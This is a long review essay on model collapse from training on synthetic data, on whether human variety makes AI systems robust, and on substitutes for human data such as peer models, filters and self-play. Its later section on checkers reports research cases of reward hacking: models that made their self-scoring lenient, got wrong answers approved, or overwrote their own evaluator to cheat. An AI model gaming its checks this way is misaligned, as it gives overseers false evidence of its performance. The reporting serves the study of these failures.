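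Robert May raised a more basic objection in 1972. He imagined n species, each of which would return to its normal level at the same rate if left alone. Any two species affected each other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects were random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, measured relative to that rate of return. A large community of this kind almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if s√(nC) is below 1, and almost certainly does not if it is above 1. With s at 0.2, the limit is 100 species if a quarter of the pairs are linked and 50 if half are.

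This does not contradict the portfolio effect, because May asked whether a community returns to its former balance, not how much its total varies. Real communities also aren't random, and the ecologist McCann recounts in a review that models built from observed food webs and plausible interaction strengths were generally more stable than random ones. But May's result shows that adding parts can be dangerous when they act strongly on one another. Models that use one another's output as input interact strongly, as do banks that can pass on their losses, but employers who screen applicants separately barely affect one another.

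### Where the comparison with AI holds

Salmon populations from different rivers rose and fell together partly because they entered the same ocean. Similarly, AI screening models from different vendors assess applicants from the same job market. If a recession leaves thousands of good applicants with gaps in their employment, every model that penalises gaps will misjudge them at the same time. Griffiths and colleagues note that diversification cannot remove a risk to which every part is vulnerable.

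The risk from shared ancestry also applies to AI models. Hatcheries made fish populations in separate rivers genetically alike, and crop hybrids that otherwise differed shared one cytoplasm. Models trained on the same data also share an origin. In tests by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data made models' failures coincide more often, although sharing a foundation model did not always do so. Visible differences between models do not always protect against shared failures either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared 38 language models and found that differences in the meaning of their answers did not predict fewer shared mistakes after accounting for differences in how the models produced those answers.

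A strain of the fungus that could infect corn with Texas cytoplasm could infect most of the country's corn. Similarly, someone who finds a way to get past a widely used screening model can use it on every employer that relies on that model, which gives attackers more reason to look for one.

The exponent z helps to show why variety among AI models is useful against faults that affect a whole model, and much less useful against scattered errors. Suppose a model screens m applicants and makes unrelated mistakes, each with the same small probability. The variance in the number of mistakes is then proportional to m, so z is 1, and dividing the applicants among several equally accurate models changes nothing. If a fault instead spoils all of a model's decisions on certain days, the variance is proportional to m², so z is 2. Dividing the applicants among ten models with independent faults then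 cuts the variance to a tenth.

The San Joaquin's small size suggests that token variety may do little to stabilise a whole system. A few employers who still rely on human judgement would barely steady the total number of wrongful rejections across a market, though they could matter a great deal to an applicant whom all the others had turned down.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A fishing fleet can make up for a poor run in one river with a good run in another, but an applicant whom every employer wrongly rejects gains nothing when somebody else is wrongly accepted. Evidence of steadier totals therefore supports claims about a system's overall performance, but does little to show whether the system treats particular people fairly or protects them from systemic rejection.

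The grassland experiments also tested mixtures against a lower standard than an employer choosing a screening system would use. They drew species at random, so they compared mixtures with the average single species, whereas the employer would compare a mixture of models with the best single model available.

The largest difference is that developers can copy, patch and redesign models. Nobody can restore a lost salmon population that had adapted to its river over many generations. A vendor that discovers its model penalises career gaps can correct every copy within days, whereas corn growers had to wait for the next season's seed. This makes uniformity less dangerous when faults are easy to notice and repair. Fast correction does not help while a fault remains hidden, and an update that introduces a new fault reaches every customer just as quickly.

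Redesign also weakens the case for preserving existing variety. Conservationists protect wild salmon populations partly because hatcheries are a poor substitute. Developers may be able to build models that respond differently to the same shock, and if they can, the ecological evidence gives no reason to prefer people over those models.

After Texas cytoplasm failed, seed companies went back to having people remove tassels by hand. They could do this because the method had been out of general use for only about a decade and ordinary seed lines still existed. The closest parallel in hiring would be to keep enough experienced recruiters to take over if a screening model had to be withdrawn. But hand removal was a good fallback because it did not depend on the faulty cytoplasm, and a second model without the first one's fault could also be a good fallback.

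## Training experiments on human data and model collapse

For language models, the closest equivalent of the old seed lines is the text that people wrote before models began producing much of what appears online. In experiments on model collapse, researchers test how much models depend on human text by training each generation on the previous one's output. The first results suggested that models would soon degrade without it. Researchers later changed the conditions and found that the outcome depends largely on whether developers keep the original data.

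### How rare cases disappear

If one CV in 1,000 mentions time off to nurse a parent, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that a training set of 1,000 CVs contains no such CV. A model that reproduced that training set perfectly would never generate one, and a second model trained only on the first one's output would have no example to learn from. If the training set happened to contain two such CVs, the first model would generate them at twice the real rate, but 1,000 CVs sampled from its output would still include none about 14% of the time. The frequency changes at random from one generation to the next, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

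Eventually only one kind of CV is left. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in this simple setting the expected number of generations before that happens grows in proportion to dataset size. With today's datasets, it could take trillions of generations. Rare cases can vanish much sooner. Something that appears three times on average is missing from about 5% of samples, whether the sample holds a thousand documents or a trillion.

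Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this statistical error and add two other sources of error. A model may be too simple for its data. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, for example, fills the gap between them with cases that do not exist. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit, even with unlimited data. Each generation of models passes its errors on to the next, so they accumulate.

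The way models generate text narrows it further. Common methods favour likely continuations, as *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) explains, so even a perfect model of human writing would produce too much typical text.

### The shrinking bell curve

The statistical error is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian or bell curve. Suppose applicants' scores follow one with variance σ². A developer draws n scores and fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those scores most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it. The expected fitted variance is σ²(1 − 1/n), slightly less than σ², because the sample average lies closer to the sampled scores than the true mean does.

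The next generation draws n scores from the fitted curve and repeats the procedure. After t generations, the expected variance is

σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 scores per generation, the curve loses 1% of its variance each time, so about 37% remains after 100 generations. With 10,000 scores per generation, 99% remains after 100 generations.

Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. The average over many runs stays constant because a few runs in which the variance grows offset the many in which it shrinks. With 100 scores per generation, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations, even with the correction. The mean also drifts, because each generation adds its own sampling error to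 those before it.

These results assume that every generation draws the same number of scores and discards the old ones. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025), proves that in Gaussian fitting and linear regression, collapse follows unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers retain earlier data. For example, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the formula above gives a total loss of about 2%, however many generations follow.

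### A first test on Wikipedia articles

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it (trained the existing model further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model predict the 64 tokens that followed each block. They fine-tuned the next generation of the model on these predictions, which formed a dataset the same size as the original.

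Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower scores are better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut it from 115 to 34. In one version of the experiment, models after the first generation trained on none of the original text and predicted real articles noticeably less well. In the other, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The second version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so keeping original text may not explain the whole difference.

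Later models produced more of the sentences to which the first model assigned high probability, and also some that it would never have produced. In one example, the researchers gave each generation a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, and the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so some of the shift toward likely sentences may come from beam search rather than from training on model output.

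They concluded that developers need lasting access to the original data and to new data that models did not generate. Their experiment supports the first recommendation better than the second, because the 10% was old text and neither version added anything new.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing the original

Internet data remains available after developers train a model on it, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared adding model-generated data to the original data with replacing the original. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short stories for young children. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one series, the new collection replaced the previous one as training data, while in the other, the researchers added it to all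 the earlier ones, including TinyStories. They trained a new model from scratch for each generation.

Prediction error rose from generation to generation when new synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Adding stories also increased the amount of training data, so the researchers ran another version in which the dataset grew just as fast but purely synthetic data replaced the old data each time. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

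Models that generate the shapes of molecules gave a similar result over eight generations. For models that generate faces, however, adding data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The later faces lost details such as glasses and accessories, although they still varied in features such as gender.

A simple mathematical model explains why adding data helps. Each generation estimates a linear rule from noisy examples, then uses the estimated rule to label a new batch and adds fresh noise. Let E be the squared error of the first estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another E, so the error after t generations is tE. If the batches accumulate, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when the model first trains on it. Its noise therefore contributes only 1/i² as much to the squared error, and the total is

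E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error always stays below about 1.64E.

| Generation | Error when new data replace old | Error when larger synthetic sets replace old | Error when new data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, the original data is only 1% of the total, yet the error has hardly changed since the tenth. In this setting, developers need to keep the original data but can let its share of the total shrink. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for a wider class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. It also constructs artificial cases outside that class in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though data accumulates.

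Synthetic data can do harm even when the error has a limit. In the linear model, the error can end up 64% higher than at the start. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also warns that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can perform worse than one trained on the real data alone.

Using TinyStories also limits what the language experiments show about people, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories. The "real" data that protected later models were therefore synthetic. Keeping a good original dataset helped, but the experiments cannot show that people had to write it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly shows that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source.

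### How 1% of synthetic data can count as collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data are synthetic. Their main result also concerns linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share p of the examples has labels from a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how wrong that rule is. If the n examples greatly outnumber the d input variables, and the noise in the labels has variance σ², the error is approximately

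σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not depend on n, so the error can never fall below it.

Suppose there are 100 input variables and both σ² and c² equal 1. A 1% synthetic share then adds 0.0001 to the error. Ordinary noise adds more than that in datasets of fewer than a million examples, so the synthetic data barely matter there. A 10% share adds 0.01, which ordinary noise exceeds only in datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples. Dohmatob and colleagues use "strong collapse" to mean this point at which more data stop helping. The term does not mean that a model with 1% synthetic data becomes useless, or that each generation is worse than the last.

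The result assumes that, as the dataset grows, the synthetic share stays the same and the synthetic labels stay equally wrong. Better generators would reduce c² and lower the limit. Giving synthetic examples less weight helps only if their weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding them.

The unusually broad definition of synthetic data covers any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so it would include labels from human assessors who share a bias. The theorem is therefore about systematic error in training data, whether the error comes from people or machines.

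Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the prediction on neural networks. For images of handwritten digits, performance stopped improving as the dataset grew. For language, they trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on children's stories written by another language model, mixed with stories from their own GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of these added stories slowed the improvement from more training. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but they observed only the slowdown.

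### Definitions that change the verdict

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether error grows without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether more data still reduce error within a single generation, so their results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Several definitions concern rising error, others concern changes in what the model generates, and one is about how much a model gains from more data.

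Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the same graph showed model collapse. In the graph, a face-generating network's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because any increase in error met its definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that adding data avoids collapse.

The Wikipedia experiment is open to the same dispute. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5–50% above that of the first model. They accept that this is collapse if the word means that models start to generate text unlike anything in the real data, but not if it means ever-growing error or the disappearance of rare text. Even the Gaussian proof combines separate effects. The distance between the original and fitted curves grows without limit because the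 mean drifts, while the loss of variance contributes only a limited amount.

The definition of model collapse most relevant to the claim that human variety makes systems robust is the loss of rare cases. A screening model can keep a low average error while losing the few examples that taught it to treat career gaps fairly. By this definition, the face generator that stopped producing faces with glasses had partly collapsed, even though its error rose slowly.

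Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast what will happen if datasets keep growing, synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it, and data quality improves. They don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases, which would harm minority groups more. They cannot say how many cases will be lost or how fast. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they were not neutral in the dispute. Their warning about rare cases is more credible because it qualifies the favorable results of their own earlier work.

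At the end of 2025, Hodel and West noted that the field still had no general definition of model collapse. In their 2026 review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu still describe collapse as generally irreversible and write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Those claims are true only for particular experiments and definitions.

### Large experiments that mix human and synthetic text

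The early experiments were about synthetic text polluting training data by accident, but developers now also produce it deliberately. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models to find out how well this works. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens, far more than in the experiments on children's stories.

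They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text. For the first, a language model rewrote web pages, either in clear, well-organised prose or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote textbook chapters using only keywords or outlines from the web. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on web text. But with larger datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%.

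Textbook-style text did worse than rewritten text. Training on it alone produced clearly higher error than training on web text, and mixtures with a lot of it also did badly. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory of model collapse. The two kinds of text probably differ because their content comes from different sources. A rewritten page can keep an unusual fact from the human original, even if the model that rewrote it would never have produced that fact unprompted. A textbook chapter written from keywords depends much more on what the generating model already contains.

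The study provides limited evidence about collapse for three reasons. It covers one round of synthetic data, so it cannot show whether errors accumulate over generations. It measures average prediction error across many kinds of text, which could hide losses in rare cases. The web text was unfiltered, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning it up, which developers could also do by removing bad pages.

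*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller comparison that used better web text. Researchers continued training a partly trained model on 10 billion tokens of real web text, synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents, or a mixture. The average scores across six benchmarks were almost identical, at 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%. Real text scored slightly higher on general knowledge (37.6% against 37.0%) and school mathematics (44.1% against 42.6%), so the developers chose it.

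### What developers report

Some developers now publish how much synthetic text they use. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. The company that prepared its data generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a mix of 20 trillion, including about 6.5 trillion made by rewriting web documents. The developers trained the model on a proportional sample of 17 trillion tokens from that mix. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up about 40% of the training data.

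Nvidia takes a similar approach with its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes rewriting pages from 110 web snapshots, taken between 2013 and 2025, to produce 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that filtered and synthetic web text together supplied about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of training and 38% in the second. These figures include human text, so the synthetic share must be lower.

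Leading models have become much more capable while developers have used more synthetic text. This is strong evidence against rapid model collapse under current practice, in which developers keep human originals, filter model output and base much of the synthetic text on human documents. We can infer little from it about what would happen if they stopped these practices.

A higher average score is weak evidence of how a model handles rare cases. The model can improve on common tasks while getting worse at an uncommon dialect or an unusual medical history, and other improvements can hide the effect of the training data. A better test would train otherwise identical models with different shares of synthetic data, repeat this for several generations, and score the models separately on rare material.

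### An archive of old human text

The successful experiments mostly relied on a fixed archive of data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept one original dataset and never added to it. The 10% that Shumailov and colleagues retained also came from the original articles. Both results suggest that a fixed stock of good data can prevent much of the damage from recursive training if later models keep training on it.

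An archive of human-written text is fairly easy to keep. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading AI companies already hold large collections of text from when the web still contained plenty of human writing. A developer who wants text that is almost certainly human can choose web snapshots taken before language models were widely used, without having to judge each document.

Developers who keep real data alongside synthetic data need to make sure that the real data survives, but they do not need to label every document. In their experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues put the original and synthetic stories into one collection and trained the models on all of it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *SynthSentry* when they object that keeping real data works only if developers can tell it apart from synthetic data.

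### A flow of new human text

Fewer experiments add new human data at each generation. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues did so with small models from Meta and Google. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote the entire previous training set, and the researchers added a fixed amount of previously unused human text. The human share fell from 100% at the first stage to 50% at the second and about 15% at the last.

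Fresh human text did not fully protect these models from collapse, though the collapse was hard to detect with fewer than six stages. A training method that ignores words the model already predicts with great confidence let the models tolerate more than twice as much synthetic data before collapsing. Each model rewrote all the earlier human text, so the experiment tested a flow of new text without an archive of the originals. The result suggests that a steady flow of new human text may not be enough if models repeatedly rewrite everything older.

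*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites research in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse. The amount probably matters, since a fixed supply of real data becomes a smaller share of the total as synthetic text builds up.

In both the archive and the flow experiments, the world stays the same, so new human text only supplies more examples from the same kind of source as the old text. But developers also need new text because the world changes, and an archive cannot help with that. Suppose the true rule in the linear model moves in one direction by a distance v each year. A model that had learned the original rule perfectly would have a squared error of v²t² after t years, which eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The π²/6 result still holds, but only for error measured against the original rule.

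CVs from 2019 contain no gaps caused by the Covid-19 pandemic, so a screening model trained on them could have preserved every rare case in its data and still misjudged many applicants in 2021.

A model can keep up with some changes without new human writing, because prices, weather readings and software logs can record them. But employers' expectations and the ways applicants describe their work come from people, at least while people still do the hiring and applying. Models will keep needing fresh human data on such subjects, however good they become.

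New human text is also harder to identify than old text, because a recent date doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. Myakala and colleagues developed a method that looks for narrow vocabulary, a lack of rare phrases, and text that is similarly predictable to several language models. Their tests were small, and in one, contaminated data did not reduce a model's accuracy, and removing too much suspect text risked discarding good human writing. Even perfect detection would preserve less variety if people who use AI begin to write more alike.

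### Variety within the data

None of these experiments isolates the effect of variety among people. That would require training models on equal amounts of human text of similar quality, with a wide range of authors in one dataset and a narrow range in the other. A thousand articles by different authors would probably contain more kinds of rare cases than a thousand by one author, even though both sets are human data.

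The available evidence is indirect. Kang and colleagues found that their synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, but training on web text did not give better results. This counts against the idea that more variety always improves average performance. It does not show whether the additional words helped with the unusual subjects they are used for.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a system that creates synthetic data by translating selected English documents into twelve priority languages of India. In tests on a related model, devoting 10% of the additional training to Indian-language text, some natural and some synthetic, brought substantial gains. Translation can add linguistic variety, such as Hindi or Tamil grammar, but each document's subject and point of view still come from whoever wrote the English original.

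Developers may also train on the same data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from data Nvidia released for its Nemotron models. A shared archive like this could protect every model that uses it from collapse but still make their failures more alike, as shared training data did in the 2022 tests by Bommasani and colleagues.

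## Training experiments with substitutes for human data

Human text limits model collapse because it gives each new model something to learn from besides earlier models' mistakes. Text from other models might do the same, since different models make different mistakes. A program that rejects wrong answers or the results of running code might also do this. If these substitutes work, training still needs an outside source of correction, but not necessarily a human one.

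### Models that learn from one another

Hodel and West extended the Wikipedia experiment of Shumailov and colleagues to groups of models. They took about 0.8 million tokens of the same articles, split them at random into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts, and fine-tuned a copy of one small model on each part. Each model then wrote continuations of the passages in its part. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models for the next round of training, and continued for ten rounds. Every group had the same total amount of text, and the researchers scored each group by its members' average perplexity on real articles.

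In the first round, when all the text was original, the single model did best because it had the most text to learn from. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best, both with Meta's OPT-125m and with OpenAI's GPT-2. The single model had the best average only over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2. The group of sixteen started poorly because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but its models improved as they trained on one another's output. When the researchers ran OPT for 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. With versions of about 350 million parameters, the best number was already 16 after ten rounds.

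Hodel and West suggest that a model gains little from its own output, which mostly repeats what it has already learned, but can gain from the output of a model that has learned something else. Two further tests support this. Adding a second identical model did not prevent collapse, and pairing OPT with GPT-2 worked better than pairing either with a copy of itself. The researchers scored each model separately, so the benefit did not come from averaging the models' answers.

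In another version, original articles replaced 10% of the model-written text in every round. This lowered perplexity, most of all for the single model, so real text provided some of the same benefit as variety. The best number of models hardly changed, so variety was still useful.

Splitting the articles made the models differ, but it also gave each one less text, which may itself have helped. Repeated training on similar text can cause overfitting, where a model fits that text too closely and does worse on anything else. When the researchers retrained a single OPT model on the same real articles in every round, its performance fell about as much as when it trained on its own output. They conclude that neither overfitting nor the amount of text fully explains the differences between groups. Still, overfitting probably accounts for some of the apparent collapse in these small models.

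In the main runs, the models differed only in which random sample of Wikipedia they had learned from, and that was enough to help. This is mild evidence that useful variety among models doesn't require variety among people, at least when the test is how well they predict typical Wikipedia text. Average perplexity could improve even if the models lost rare cases.

A side experiment varied the source of the text. One model learned from Wikipedia articles and another from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Each was tested on its own kind of text, and the pair had lower perplexity than a single model trained and tested on both kinds. The improvement could come from specialising rather than from learning from more varied writers.

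### How long the benefit lasts

Twenty rounds of training cannot show what eventually happens, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* answers that question for linear regression and a broad class of similar methods. In the paper, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to the error it would have after training on the same amount of real data. A stable data source is one that never retrains, such as an archive of human text or a model that its developers have frozen. A model collapses if it receives no data from a stable source, either directly or through other models. Any model that receives data from such a model, even indirectly, also collapses. All other models avoid collapse.

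A model can therefore collapse even if most of its data is human. Suppose one model trains only on its own output, so its squared error after t rounds is about tE, as in the linear model of the previous section. A second model takes 10% of its data from the first and 90% from people. It inherits a tenth of the first model's error, and so a hundredth of the squared error, or 0.01tE. After 100 rounds, the inherited part equals E, the squared error the second model would have had with real data alone. After 1,000 rounds, it is 10E. The second model collapses by this definition, but so slowly that its developers would have plenty of time to stop using the first model's output.

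In Hodel and West's main runs, the models trained on no original articles after the first round. If the theory carries over to language models, all of those groups would eventually collapse, including the group of sixteen, so variety would only delay the decline. The version with 10% original text gave every model a stable source, which should keep the error within limits. A frozen model could be that source instead of human text, but it would keep whatever faults it had when it was frozen.

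Models that learn from one another also become more alike, which reduces the variety that made the exchange useful. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed models that each train on their own real data and on other models' output. Suppose half of each model's data is its own and half comes from a pool that all the models contribute to equally. Because the pooled half is the same for every model, models that reproduce their training data accurately will have average outputs that differ half as much as their real datasets do, so the variance between them is a quarter as large. If three quarters of the data comes from the pool, the variance falls to a sixteenth.

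Wei and colleagues tested this on four image generators. One could use all ten categories in a standard collection of small photographs, and the others could each use two or three, such as cats and deer. When the models exchanged images, their outputs generally became more alike as the share of synthetic images rose and as the exchange network grew denser. In the theory, the variety that survives comes from each model's own real data. That data could come from different groups of people, but also from different instruments or places.

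### Filtering what models write

Filtering synthetic data with a checker can make it better than the model's unfiltered output. Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems and gets 700 right. If a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, it passes 630 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the next model trains on answers that are about 95% right. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proposed this kind of filtering to keep benefiting from synthetic data, and tested it on tasks that included summarising news with Meta's Llama-2. They concluded that "verification is all you need", which leaves open where the checker gets its information.

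In later experiments, much of that information came from people. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to draw handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a checker selected the most realistic 10% of the model's new images of each digit, and the model retrained on those. The model reached 21.2 on a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without a checker, the images degraded severely.

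The best checker, however, had been trained on 60,000 real images. Checkers trained on fewer gave smaller gains, and some made the model worse. The corrections therefore still came from people's handwriting, through the checker. In a second experiment, the checker kept the news summaries that shared the most words with the original human-written ones, so it also depended on people's work.

Yi and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that repeated filtering can pull a model towards whatever the checker treats as correct. Suppose the true value is 0, the checker treats 2 as correct, and the model starts at −3. If each round halves the distance between the model and the checker's value, the model moves to −0.5, then 0.75, then about 1.4, and keeps approaching 2. Its error shrinks in the first round and grows in every later one, so a developer who tested the method for only one round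 would think it worked.

Filtering can also speed up the loss of rare cases. Suppose 1% of CVs mention time off to nurse a parent, and a checker accepts 60% of these but 90% of the rest. Even if each model reproduces the filtered data perfectly, the share of such CVs falls by about a third per round and is below 0.02% after ten rounds. Yi and colleagues think a similar effect limited their digit generator, because the checker was more likely to reject the kinds of images that the model drew poorly.

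Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tried to protect a model's weak skills during instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions with good answers. They found that synthetic questions improved some of the school-maths skills in which a Llama model was already strong, but worsened weak ones such as algebra and scheduling. Their method therefore identifies weak skills, has the model write new questions about them, and favours questions to which the model gives several different plausible answers. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, then checks the answers.

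The researchers tested this on five small models, adding the new questions to an original set of human examples. After five rounds, the models' average scores on four reasoning tests were 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points higher than with the human examples alone. One model kept improving for nine rounds, though by less each time. Two simpler ways of generating questions, with the same checker, did worse than the human examples alone on all five models, so the gains depended on the choice of questions and not only on a good checker. The training data still included the human examples, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller models may have gained some knowledge from GPT-5 mini through its answers.

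### Checkers that share a model's mistakes

If the checker in the maths example accepted 90% of the wrong answers as well as 90% of the right ones, 70% of the accepted answers would be right, the same as before checking. This is a particular danger when a model checks its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model both wrote and scored answers during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Over 400 training steps, the model's result on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points. It used the same parameters for writing and scoring, so training could raise the scores just by making the scoring more lenient.

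Freezing the checker removes that route, but the model can still learn to exploit the checker's blind spots. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, found both problems in image generators that scored their own work. The scores rose while independent measures of quality fell. Occasional scores from a separate model helped counter this.

Even a little outside correction can prevent training from failing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to reason from an evaluator's judgements alone. Its accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get wrong answers approved. Supplying the true answers to 1% of the questions prevented the drop. If people have to supply those answers, training still needs their work, but it may need far less than the volume of data suggests.

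A checker's consistent errors do more harm than its random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one study, the checker gave the wrong verdict on 40% of questions, but the model reached 72% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", and the share of right answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but a model can learn to produce whatever the checker consistently rewards by mistake.

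Extra checkers, like extra judges, help only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were only about as useful as two independent ones.

Checking may also get harder as models improve. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI checker that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. People may also find a strong model's mistakes harder to spot, so replacing the AI checker with people would not necessarily solve the problem.

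### Games, code and proofs

Some checks depend very little on anyone's judgement. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. Developers can run a program to see whether it gives the right output. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. In autumn 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of several famous open problems, and Lean has checked some of them. A diverse group of mathematicians might suggest better ideas for a proof, but their agreement does not determine whether it is valid.

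These checks cover only what somebody has specified. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Software tests leave larger gaps. In one study, an automated attacker looked for incorrect repairs that would still pass a standard benchmark's tests, and found them for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. When language models wrote tests for such repairs, 62% of their tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. In another study, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. For now, people are useful for deciding what to test and noticing when a test measures the wrong thing.

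Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed human data from the earliest stage of training. They started with two models with random parameters. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The researchers rewarded programs that built on what the second model had recently learned. They had first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but random output is hard to predict and teaches nothing.

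The second model trained on no natural data, yet its predictions of English text, images, speech and music improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power. They did use some web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate. The model improved much more slowly when they drew programs from a fixed distribution instead of adapting the data to the model. Cowsik and colleagues expected the model to learn patterns that many kinds of data share, such as copying and nesting, which they distinguish from the facts and symbols particular to one dataset. The model can learn from program output that sequences often repeat, but not who won an election or what "redundant" means on a British CV.

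*G-Zero* (2026) reports that language models can improve by self-play on open-ended tasks, where answers cannot be checked against a rule or answer key. One part of the system proposes questions and hints aimed at the model's blind spots, and another learns from the hints. This counts against the view that self-play works only where answers can be checked. But the method starts with language models that have already learned a great deal from human text. Its training signal measures how hard a question is and how informative a hint is, but does not directly measure whether people would find the answer good.

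### Where people are what the model has to get right

In mathematics, programming and games, formal checks can correct a model whether or not the people around it are diverse. Instruments can also record some news events, such as an earthquake or a fall in share prices, but what was said in a private meeting usually reaches a model only through somebody who was there. In such cases, several witnesses with different interests are more useful than one, for the same reason that several judges are.

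Language use is different because speakers determine what is correct. If young applicants start using a word in a new sense, a checker trained on older text will treat it as a mistake, and filtering will remove it.

A model learning taste and values has to learn, among other things, how people disagree. Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain cover letters and 40% prefer lively ones. A system that always keeps the more popular version will soon produce only plain letters, even if every judge is human. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting the outputs with the highest reward eliminates variety in this way. Preserving the minority's taste requires data from both groups and a training method that maintains the proportions of their preferences.

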